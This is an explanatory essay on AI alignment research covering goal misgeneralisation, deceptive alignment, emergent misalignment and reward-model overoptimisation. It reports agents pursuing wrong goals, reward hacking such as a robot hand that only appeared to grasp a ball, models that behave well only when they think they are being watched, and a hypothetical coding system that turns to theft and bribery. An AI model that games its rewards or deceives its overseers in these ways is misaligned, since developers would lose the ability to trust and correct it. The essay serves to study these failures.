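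An agent can also learn a wrong goal that doesn't perfectly match the intended one during training. In Keys and Chests, the agent needs a key for every chest and earns reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that grabbed every key did well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it happens more often than opening chests.

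In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that training can leave an agent with the wrong goal. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the intended and wrong goals call for different behaviour in only a share α of training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α in average reward. If training stops once average reward is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, training may produce that agent. Suppose that after release the goals call for different behaviour in a share β of levels, and that pursuing the wrong goal can reduce reward by more than *C* in each of them. The agent's average loss can then exceed β*C*. For example, if α and ε are 0.01, β is 0.9 and *C* is 0.5, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average in training but can lose more than 0.45 after release.

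The theorem shows that training can produce such an agent, but not how often it will. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their experiments, many of which they designed to produce the failure.

### A guide that goes the wrong way

One example used an agent that another team built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere, lost reward for visiting a wrong one, and could observe the reward it had just received. In training, a partner sometimes visited the spheres in the right order, then disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

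Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed the new partner around the obstacles despite repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could have noticed its falling reward and started exploring instead. Training had never directly rewarded the agent for following, but it had included a side task of predicting the partner's position, which may have encouraged the habit.

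The same agent also showed a clear capability failure when the researchers turned its view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Competently following the bad guide earned a large negative total, which is worse than the 0 or 1 an agent usually earns in this game by doing nothing or moving at random.

Langosco and colleagues tried to measure this contrast. For each path through a grid, they compared how probable the path would be if it came from an agent or from a "device". The agent heads for some square, with every square equally likely to be its destination, while the device reacts to the cell in front of it by a fixed rule. The probability that a path came from an agent was more than 99.9% for paths that led reliably to the wrong square and 7% for paths that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start. The researchers scripted these paths to imitate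 each failure, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

### Whether a confused system is a harmless one

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has given a reason to think such failures are limited. He argues that serious harm takes intelligence, and that gradient descent can build intelligence only in parts of a network that do something during training. The forum post *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* extends this into the "aligned or benign" conjecture that if an agent trained with the right objective is in a situation too different from its training for it to stay aligned, it won't act intelligently either.

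The sphere-visiting agent is a counterexample to the conjecture, but it also shows that the conjecture holds for some changes. The upside-down view disrupted everything the agent could do. With the bad guide, the agent could still steer and avoid obstacles, and only the result of following the guide changed. So the danger depends on what has changed, and a large change may be safer than a small one that affects only whether a habit serves its purpose.

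The conjecture is also stronger than Christiano's claim. He accepted that a harmful failure could use machinery that runs in training but behaves badly under other conditions, as the CoinRun agent's running and jumping do.

One commenter agrees with the post that any working mechanism must also have been active in training, and hopes researchers could therefore find it by examining the network's internals, but argues that it need not serve the same goal in new conditions. More generally, according to another reply, a trained model relies on many simplifying assumptions about the world, and those that keep it aligned could fail before those that keep it capable.

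A third reply is to shut a system down whenever its inputs become unfamiliar. If a factory robot opened the emergency exit, for example, it would see daylight and open sky. A model trained on factory scenes can't compress those images well, so a simpler controller would stop the robot. One objection is that a new AI-run machine on the factory floor might look ordinary enough to pass this check and still cause the robot to misbehave. The detectors' poor results on CoinRun support this objection.

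### Faulty rewards and changed conditions

Alignment researchers often distinguish outer from inner misalignment. Shah and colleagues define outer misalignment as a gap between what designers want and the objective they write down, and inner misalignment as a gap between that objective and what the system pursues.

The forum post *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* argues that many failures classed as inner are outer. Suppose a system does something bad after release, whether or not it has a goal of its own. If the same act would have earned a high reward in training, the reward was faulty. If it would have earned a low one, either training didn't fully optimise the reward, or the situation was missing from training or too rare to matter. In the second case, conditions have changed, and the developers trained the system on the wrong situations.

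The post uses evolution as an example, treating it as a training process that rewards having descendants. Birth control did not exist when human desires evolved, so its effect on fertility comes from changed conditions. Masturbation did exist, and evolution did not eliminate it, so the post counts it as a real inner failure.

The argument is hard to fault as an account of causes, but critics object that it groups ordinary errors with wrong goals. Researchers introduced the idea of inner misalignment to single out one especially worrying way of generalising badly. Developers can never simulate every condition a system will meet, so under this argument almost any accident after release would count as a fault in the choice of training situations. The objection is fair, because the clumsy warehouse robot and the one that fills a stairwell would get the same diagnosis, but better skills would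 help only the first.

People also apply the labels inconsistently. *Pop quiz*, another forum post, reports how more than ten full-time alignment researchers classified failures described to them. Most called one scenario outer misalignment, and almost all called another inner misalignment, although the second was the same scenario with more information. For a particular failure, it is more useful to ask what the training rewarded, what changed, and which skills carried over.

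### A system that recognises the change

In deceptive alignment, the system recognises the difference between training and use, whereas there is no evidence that the CoinRun agent detected that the coin had moved. The deceptive system has a goal its designers didn't intend, and it knows they would correct it or shut it down if they saw it act on that goal. It therefore behaves well for as long as it thinks they are watching.

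Shah and colleagues imagine an extreme case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a very capable system only pretends to do its task as intended. In training, it behaves identically to a system that does the task as intended, so even a perfect scoring rule gives both the same score. In their illustration, a programming system learns the goal of getting people to click "merge" on its code. At first, writing useful code is the best way to get clicks. Once the system understands how its developers supervise it, it finds that theft and bribery work better. Shah and colleagues call the story quite implausible as written, but they know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

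The argument shows that training scores alone can't rule out a deceptive system, but not how likely training is to produce one. That depends on whether a deceptive system or one with the intended goal is easier to learn. A deceptive system also needs much more than the CoinRun agent had, including a goal that makes waiting worthwhile, an understanding of its developers, and a way to tell a test from real use.

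Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish test settings from real deployment more often than they used to. A model can do this without any hidden goal, for instance by recognising the style of test questions. The ability still weakens safety tests, because good behaviour in a test is poor evidence of how a model will behave in deployment if it can tell when it is being tested.

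Developers may also be able to detect deception, because a system that hides its goal must somewhere represent that they would object to it. Shah and colleagues hope that tools for examining a network's internals could find this representation, but they add that training against such a tool could produce a system that deceives the tool as well.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws, and the models then behaved badly on many unrelated subjects. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. When the training data contained flawed code only after a particular trigger, the broader misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger, so a test without it would have missed the problem.

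In CoinRun, the reward for touching the coin was correct, but here the training examples themselves were bad, and their influence spread surprisingly far. Other researchers have reduced the spread by adding explicit requests for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. One proposed explanation is that training puts less pressure on the model's general character to change when the prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour.

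Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested whether anyone can predict such effects. They chose 24 traits, including power-seeking, cooperation and sycophancy, and increased them one at a time in three language models. They had four ways of doing so, though not every model could use all of them:

- a written instruction to show the trait
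- eight examples of it in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait

Another language model then scored the answers for every trait from 0 to 100. For a trained trait *A* and a different trait *B*, the spillover is

*S*(*A* → *B*) = score for *B* after training on *A* − score for *B* before

The researchers rescaled the scores so that a change near 0 or 100 counts for more, then divided by how much the scores for *B* typically vary. Across the successful runs, the average change in the other traits was about a quarter as large as the change in the intended one.

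They then compared ways of predicting the spillover from fine-tuning. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means a method ranked all the effects correctly and 0 means it did no better than chance.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the observed spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| A written instruction to the same model | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
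| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 at best |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecasts | 0.24 |

When asked only whether a trait would rise, fall or stay the same, the models were right about themselves 60% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 was right 64% of the time. The best method in the table requires developers to run the same training on another model and observe the result. Using an instruction in the prompt to try out the effect of training takes much less work and is not much worse.

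Training for some harmless-looking traits increased worrying ones in all three models. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised its self-preservation score by 1.10 units. Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, perhaps because a model that learns to cooperate says yes more often to everyone. Some of that rise may be unrelated to cooperation, since fine-tuning one of the models on other traits raised compliance by 0.56 on average. Apparently, almost any further training moved that model back towards its state before it became an assistant.

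Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of model, method and trait only once and only spot-checked the automatic scores against human judgement. The example answers also contained hints of traits other than the intended one, so some of the spillover may come from the data rather than from how the models generalise. The study still supports its advice to repeat safety tests after any fine-tuning, however innocent the purpose.

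### Whether "goal" is the right word

A sceptic can say that the CoinRun agent has no goal and has only learned to press "right" and jump when something is in the way. One commenter on the "aligned or benign" conjecture similarly notes that the toy experiments can be explained by the network finding the wrong algorithm.

The experiments give this view some support. The CoinRun agent had two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the estimate was highest at the end wall, and that a visible coin made no clear difference to it. They then let the agent pass through the wall. If being at the wall had been the agent's goal, it should have stayed there, but it ran on through in all 114 cases. The two parts didn't share even a wrong goal, so it is odd to speak of the agent as a whole having one.

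Shah and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining a goal through behaviour. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well, whether or not the system has an inner representation of the goal or a desire for it. This definition is clear but broad. In an appendix, they apply it to an image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, and say that its goal is to detect snow. On that reading, every shortcut is a wrong goal, so the term "goal misgeneralisation" no longer refers to an especially dangerous kind of failure.

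*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) distinguishes more strictly between a system's purpose, which is what developers optimise it to do, and its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. Every trained system has a purpose, but some may have no goal in this sense. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't show a network that has learned to optimise for anything internally.

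The loose sense of "goal" is often enough for predicting behaviour. "It heads right" correctly predicts what the CoinRun agent will do in thousands of new levels, including where it will end up when the coin is elsewhere. The argument for catastrophe needs the stricter sense, because it depends on a system finding new ways to achieve its goal and protecting that goal from interference. The CoinRun agent shows no sign of doing either. In the language-model studies, it is doubtful that even the loose sense applies, since a higher score for "power-seeking" on a set of written questions shows a tendency in what a model writes, not a plan to acquire power.

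### Searching for situations that expose a wrong goal

If two goals differ only in rare situations, developers can search for those situations and train on them. This is adversarial training, with whole environments in place of altered pixels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a version in which an adversary picks the levels with the most regret, meaning the gap between the best reward anyone could get in a level and the reward the agent gets. The objective is

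min over π of max over Λ of E[regret of π in level *z*], with *z* drawn from Λ

where π is the agent's policy and Λ is any distribution over levels. In a maze where an agent always runs to the corner, the adversary moves the cheese elsewhere, since that is where the agent loses most. It keeps doing so until the agent follows the cheese.

The adversary has to choose mazes by regret rather than low reward. If it looked for low reward, it could choose mazes in which no agent can reach the cheese, and the agent in training would learn nothing from them about what to pursue.

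If the agent can observe which level it is in, a perfect policy has zero regret in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε on every distribution over these levels, including the one it meets after release. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this because it minimizes average loss, which rare losses barely affect.

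In simple grid-world experiments, ordinary training on random levels produced agents with wrong goals, and the regret-based methods did so less often. They still failed in some cases because, in practice, the adversary doesn't always find the worst level and the agent doesn't always learn from it.

The guarantee also requires a simulator that can produce the revealing situations and a reward that is still correct in them, and developers may lack either. Both are easy to provide when the task is finding cheese in a maze. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training without anybody noticing. Their example is a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for a user's meetings with friends, and keeps booking them during the pandemic, when the user would prefer a video call. An adversary could have exposed this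 problem only if its designers had thought to let it vary public health conditions.

The outlook is worse for a system that hides its goal. Such a system would reveal its goal only in real use, so a simulator helps only if the system can't tell the simulation from real use. Adversarial training has also failed to remove bad behaviour that researchers deliberately planted in language models.

### Testing on requirements kept out of training

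Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose to test a system on objectives that it did not train on. They break up what developers want into many separate requirements. Each consists of a loss ℓ, a distribution of situations *D* and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. A good system *h* keeps this probability low:

P( E[ℓ(*h*, *x*)] > τ ), with *x* drawn from *D*, for a randomly chosen requirement

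A self-driving car might be required both to drive much as people do on ordinary roads and to avoid collisions in dangerous situations. If it is trained on a single average loss, slightly better predictions of routine steering can offset hitting rare obstacles. A separate threshold for each requirement prevents this, because the car gets no credit for improving on a requirement it already meets.

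Developers train a system on some requirements and test it on newly drawn ones. Suppose they want to reject any system that misses more than 5% of all requirements by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they accept a 5% risk of letting such a system through. By the paper's theorem, 120 new requirements with 35 situations each are enough if the system has to pass every one. The result holds whatever the system's size or training, as long as the developers finalized the system before drawing the test. If they adjust it after a failure, they need new requirements.

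A dangerous goal may affect behavior much less often than that. If it affects one requirement in a thousand, a test with 120 requirements will include none of the affected ones about 89% of the time. To lower the tolerance from 5% to 0.1%, developers would need nearly 6,000 requirements. A search for failures could find the same problem with far fewer tests, but only if it can reach the situation where the problem occurs, and a search that finds nothing doesn't provide this kind of guarantee.

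The guarantee also covers only the collection of requirements that the developers draw from. If the coin is at the right-hand end in all of them, the CoinRun agent passes, however many the developers hold back for testing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to build a collection that represents what people want. They also leave open how many requirements a system must train on before it will meet unfamiliar ones, which is the question goal misgeneralisation raises. Their test can reveal that a system has failed to generalise across the requirements, but a system that recognises the test and behaves well only during it would pass.

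## When a system's own search finds the errors in its objective

A system can also go wrong by pursuing exactly the objective its developers gave it, if that objective contains errors. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers. Many agents also have a value function, a network that predicts how much reward will follow from a situation. Both learn from limited data, so they misjudge some inputs, as classifiers do.

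A planner searches for high scores by predicting the outcomes of many actions and picking the action whose outcome scores highest. Training against a reward model is also a search, because it strengthens whatever behaviour the reward model scores highly. When two options are equally good, but the scoring network overrates one and rates the other correctly, both kinds of search favour the overrated one. So even if the network's errors average out to zero over all the options, they don't average out over the options the search selects, and the search finds these errors without an attacker.

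### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans. Each has a true value *V*, and the reward model adds an independent error *X*, so the plan's score is *U* = *V* + *X*. Both *V* and *X* come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 draws from that curve averages 3.24, so the highest score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6.

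To find how much of that score is real, one can use a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When both averages are zero, it becomes

E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u* · Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*))

Here the variances are equal, so the winning plan's score is half true value and half error, about 2.3 each, even though the average error over all 1,000 plans is zero. A planner that ranked plans by true value would have found one worth 3.2.

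Searching still helps in this example. With a million plans, the winner scores about 6.9 and has a true value of about 3.4. A less accurate reward model makes the gap between score and true value much larger. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of the score reflects true value, so the best of 1,000 plans scores about 10 but is worth about 1. Even then, more search never lowers the expected true value.

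### When a few errors are enormous

That reassuring result depends on very large errors being extremely rare. A plan can reach a score of 10 with a value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a value of 0 and an error of 10. Under the two standard bell curves, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely, because each further step from the mean cuts the probability by a larger factor. A very high score is therefore good evidence of a fairly high value.

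The result is different when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding *x* eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. For example, suppose an error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*², for any *x* above 1. Among 1,000 plans, the largest error is typically around 40, while the highest true value is about 3. The plan with the largest error usually wins, and its true value is almost that of a plan picked at random. On average, the winner is worth about 0.08 instead of 2.3. With a million plans, it is worth about 0.003, so more search has removed nearly all of the gain.

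*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If value and error are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the expected value of plans that score above a threshold approaches the average of all plans as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

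"Catastrophic" here means only that the search gains nothing. With independent errors, the selected plan can't be worse on average than a random one. A search does harm when the errors depend on what the plan does. For instance, smiling faces are normally a good sign that people are happy, but a system that searched for smiles could create a world with more lifelike dolls than people, where smiles would be almost no evidence of happiness. Leo Gao considers this kind of dependence much more likely to cause catastrophic failure than independent errors with heavy tails.

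Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light tails, though scores for strings of random tokens were ambiguous for one model. They also searched for high-scoring strings with a method adapted from attacks on chatbots. The best string scored 2.24, compared with about 0.33 for ordinary answers, so the search didn't find an enormous error. They warn that future reward models could have heavier tails, since heavy tails are common in real-world data.

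### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how far developers can optimise a language model against a reward model before its answers get worse. Having people judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the language model's answers had really improved.

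They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's weights to raise the proxy's score. To measure how far either method had moved from the initial model π₀ to a new model π, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π(*y*) · log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)), summed over all answers *y*

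This is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to answers the old one rarely gave. For best-of-*n*, it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

In both cases, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation. Two simple formulas fit the gold score as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. Setting their derivatives to zero gives the peaks.

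| Method | Gold score at distance *d* | Distance at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | *d*(α − β*d*) | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) |
| Reinforcement learning | *d*(α − β log *d*) | e^(α/β − 1) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |

The constant α describes how quickly optimisation raises the gold score at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Both vary with the method and reward model. For best-of-*n* with α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers to choose from and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. The gain would disappear at *d* = 5, which requires about 200 billion answers.

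Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold near the start, because its slope is infinite there.

Larger proxies were harder to exploit, with β falling smoothly as their size increased. Training them on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same.

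Independent bell-curve errors can't explain these results, because they would make the gold score rise for as long as the proxy score does. Gao and colleagues attribute the later fall mainly to out-of-distribution failure. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy might learn to reward length, and optimisation would then produce answers far longer than any in that data. Image classifiers learn the same kind of shortcut, but here the search itself produces the inputs on which the shortcut fails.

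The experiment treated the gold model's judgements as correct, so it didn't measure any difference between those judgements and what people want. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their language models to be able to deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they warn that the trends might not hold for models that can.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Developers can also train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't avoid overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

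Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a model much like the selection example. Possible answers have independent true values from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the developers know only the results of *M* comparisons between them. If the KL divergence may not exceed *K*, the expected gain is at most

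σ · √(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit *K* applies because a policy that stays close to the initial one can't give the best answers very often. The other limit applies because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and nothing is known about the rest. Even a perfect choice among the relevant ones can't be expected to beat the best of that many draws from a bell curve.

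To test the effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on different numbers of comparisons (*M*), from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score that any amount of best-of-*n* search achieved. A formula based on log *M* explained 99.0%, too close to tell which is right, but the square root fitted the larger proxies' results better. Growth in direct proportion to *M* explained only 57.1% of the variation for the smallest proxy.

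Either way, more data helps slowly, because the square root of log *M* rises by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting *K* grow in line with log *M*. Optimising less than this gives up some of the possible gain, while optimising more risks overoptimisation. As in the earlier experiments, a gold model supplied the preferences, so people's judgements might follow a different curve.

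### Exploited scores

Systems had exploited faulty scores before anyone measured overoptimisation this way. Kwa and colleagues describe a 2016 agent that exploited a scoring rule written by its developers to get a high score in a racing game without completing the course. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand, trained on people's judgements in 2017, that misled its judges by only appearing to grasp a ball. Both systems learned these behaviours by trial and error, without needing to understand how their scores worked.

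Language models have exploited reward models in a similar way. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues saw optimised models write very long answers even when short ones would have been better.

### Which alignment methods rely on a model that could be fooled

Many proposals for aligning a powerful system use a helper model to train or check it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR AI, examines what would happen if the main system could exploit its helper. The ratings in the paper are FAR AI's subjective judgements.

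| Method | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AI systems | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial tests | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

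These ratings depend largely on whether the system has an incentive to fool its helper. When the helper is a reward model, fooling it is one way to do well in training, so training will strengthen any behaviour that happens to fool it. Scalable oversight, in which AI helpers assist people in judging work too difficult to judge alone, has the same weakness because the helpers' verdicts still supply the training signal. It may protect against a system that fools people, but not if the system also fools their helpers.

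A system that imitates people gains nothing from exploiting a helper, because training rewards it only for matching their examples. The closest equivalent is memorising the examples too exactly, which is fairly harmless. But the system's abilities are limited to about human level.

Imitative amplification is meant to get past that limit by having an imitation-trained model query copies of itself. The model has an incentive to avoid questions that would make the copies fail, which directs the search away from errors. But it may also have unusually good information about its own weaknesses, and one bad answer could spread to all the answers that depend on it.

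Auditing tools check a system without training it, which removes the direct incentive to fool them. Some pressure remains if developers keep changing the training until the system passes. A system with long-term goals that knew about an audit might also try to fool it, though it would have few chances to practise. Auditing can stop developers from releasing a misaligned system, but it can't align the system.

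### Whether a search for high scores is an attack

John Maxwell, writing on a forum for alignment researchers, objects that adversarial examples are a poor model for how a system's search finds errors in its objective. An attacker looks for the inputs that a network handles worst, while a system that maximises its objective looks for inputs that score well, without selecting for error as such. The system might still pick an input that the network misjudges, but Maxwell thinks the two cases have little in common beyond the fact that every network misjudges some inputs.

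The selection example supports him. The most overrated of the 1,000 plans has an error of about 3.2, and its true value is zero on average. Someone looking for the reward model's worst overestimate would pick that plan. The planner instead picks one with an error of about 2.3 and a true value of about 2.3, because a high true value raises the score just as an error does.

Maxwell adds that a wide choice of actions can make the problem easier, because a system that is uncertain about its estimates can repeat something people have already approved, or do nothing. He proposes a benchmark to measure this directly. A program would receive noisy examples of an unknown function and have to find a good input in a region where it has few or no examples. Most inputs would have negative values, and the program could abstain for a score of zero. He considers the usual test for adversarial examples an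 odd special case in which the program can choose between only two inputs, one of them selected to cause an error.

He is right about what the search optimizes, so successful attacks on image classifiers are only indirect evidence about planners. But whether the difference between a planner and an attacker matters in practice depends on the errors. In the heavy-tailed example, the two usually pick the same plan, because the largest error outweighs any difference in true value. And in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score eventually fell even though the search optimized only the proxy's score.

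### An agent that wants diamonds

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, accepts that no reward model could withstand a very capable planner that searches for whatever scores highest. He argues that developers should not build such a planner, and that a capable agent doesn't have to work this way.

His example is an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. In one design, the AI tries to get the highest possible rating from a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the grader consults simulated people, the highest-rated plan may be one that confuses them into reporting an enormous number. In the other design, the agent cares about diamonds. Its idea of a diamond may be imprecise, but it uses that idea to decide what to do and doesn't look for whatever would activate it most strongly. The agent can also choose what to think about, and it has a reason not to search for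 plans that would fool it, because it can predict that such a search won't produce many diamonds.

People seem to work this way. Someone can value doing well at school without defining it exactly, and they don't look for the thought that would make them feel most successful. Someone who considers three plans for next month may overrate one because of a passing mood, but the mistake is unlikely to be disastrous.

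In a forum exchange about this view, a critic imagined a fake diamond that is much easier to make than a real one and that counts as real under the agent's values. The agent would still avoid plans that tamper with its mind, but between diamonds and fakes it would choose the fakes, because it could make far more of them. Reflection wouldn't correct this, because by the agent's own standards it isn't a mistake.

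A defender of Turner's view replied that the agent would first need a reason to think of the fakes. Making fakes takes different steps from making diamonds, so the agent wouldn't make them by accident. Training had strengthened thoughts that led to diamonds, such as the thought of studying geology, and had never strengthened a search for loopholes in the agent's idea of a diamond. As the agent learned more about diamonds, its idea of them would also become more accurate.

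The critic answered that capable planners have new ideas. A person who values saving lives might decide to freeze people's heads so that a computer can simulate them later, even though nothing in their past rewarded such a plan. An agent with limited time can't consider every plan, but there is no reason to expect it to miss exactly the plans its values would lead it to misjudge.

To show that selection needn't find the worst errors, the defender compared planning to generating pictures of faces. Suppose a program trained on real faces generates 10,000 pictures, and a face classifier picks the five it rates highest. The defender expected all five to be faces, even though a search that could change every pixel would find meaningless pictures with higher ratings. An agent that mostly generates plans like those that worked before would be protected from the worst errors in the same way.

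The two agreed about one design, which picks a possible future *h* with probability

*P*(*h*) = e^(*U*(*h*)/*T*) / Σ e^(*U*(*h*′)/*T*), summed over all possible futures *h*′

where *U* is the agent's value function. When *T* is small, almost all the probability goes to the futures with the highest *U*, however strange they are, so the value function must have no exploitable errors. They continued to disagree about agents in which one network chooses actions and learns from another network's scores. If the scoring network overvalues blue diamonds, the critic expected the agent to learn this and reach for a bucket of blue paint. The defender thought that it would learn only from situations that had come up in training.

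The comparison with faces is the defender's best argument, and it fits the earlier finding that random changes rarely cause the errors that a search finds. But the agent gets this protection by considering only familiar kinds of plan, and developers want capable agents partly because they can come up with unfamiliar ones. Turner's argument also requires that training give the agent the intended value, and the CoinRun agent shows that this is not guaranteed.

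Turner's argument is about a trained agent's motives, and he explicitly doesn't object to using a grader during training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning searched for high scores, so the language models didn't need to have high scores as a motive. These results therefore don't refute Turner, and a training process that overoptimised its reward model could still produce an agent with the motives he describes.

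### Limiting the search

Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the system's KL divergence from the initial model, to keep the system where its reward model is accurate. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that this penalty worked no better than stopping training early. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, although they caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

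With heavy-tailed errors, even a very strict limit on KL divergence may not help. Suppose one answer in a trillion from the initial model mistakenly gets a score of over a million. A new model gives such answers once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score is at least 10 points higher, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015, over a thousand times less than for picking the better of two answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily large increase in average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. They don't show that training would find such a policy, and they note that a bounded reward prevents this failure. However, Turner points out that with a bounded reward, many bad plans might also get the highest possible score.

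Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the search more directly. The system ranks the options from some trusted source, such as plans a person might propose, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. No option is more than 1/*q* times as likely to be picked as it was in the source, so if a share δ of the source's plans would be disastrous, the chance of picking one is at most δ/*q*.

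If one plan in 100,000 has a wildly inflated score, a system that picks at random from the top 1% will choose such a plan at most once in a thousand times. With bell-curve errors, the plan it chooses is worth about 1.9 on average, only a little less than the 2.3 for the best of 1,000. With the heavy-tailed errors, its plan is worth about 0.2, which is still very little but better than the 0.08 for the best of 1,000. Picking from the top 1% makes any plan at most 100 times as likely to be chosen. The same cap would rule out the policy that gets past even a strict KL limit, because that policy makes some answers ten million times as likely.

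The guarantee's value depends on the source of plans. Turner asks what that source should be and whether any threshold would leave mostly plans that really produce diamonds. If the source is a random sequence of actions, even the top 1% may contain few good plans. If it is human behaviour, the system can't do much that people would almost never do. The guarantee also weakens over repeated choices. A system that picks at random from the better half of its options at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence of actions about a million times as likely as it is under the source.

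Developers can instead keep updating the reward model with new comparisons, so that it learns about the answers the system has started to give. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. After *k* equal rounds, the gold score for reinforcement learning is then

*d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*)

Compared with a single round, this makes the peak *k* times as far away and *k* times as high. The estimate can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. Updating also does not remove the shortfall from ordinary random error, which they associate with α.

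*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that the system might also find new errors faster than people can correct them. The system might also learn to fool the people who make the comparisons. If people thought the robot hand was holding the ball, more comparisons from them would only have reinforced the reward model's mistake.

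## Whether more capable systems still fail in these ways

In 2018, the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether better machine learning would get rid of such errors. Commenting on a summary of Christiano's research plans, Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "squiggles" in whatever a network learns. These are inputs that look typical of the training data but break the labelling the developers intended. He thought that a powerful intelligence could find them, and that developers couldn't remove them just by using more computing power.

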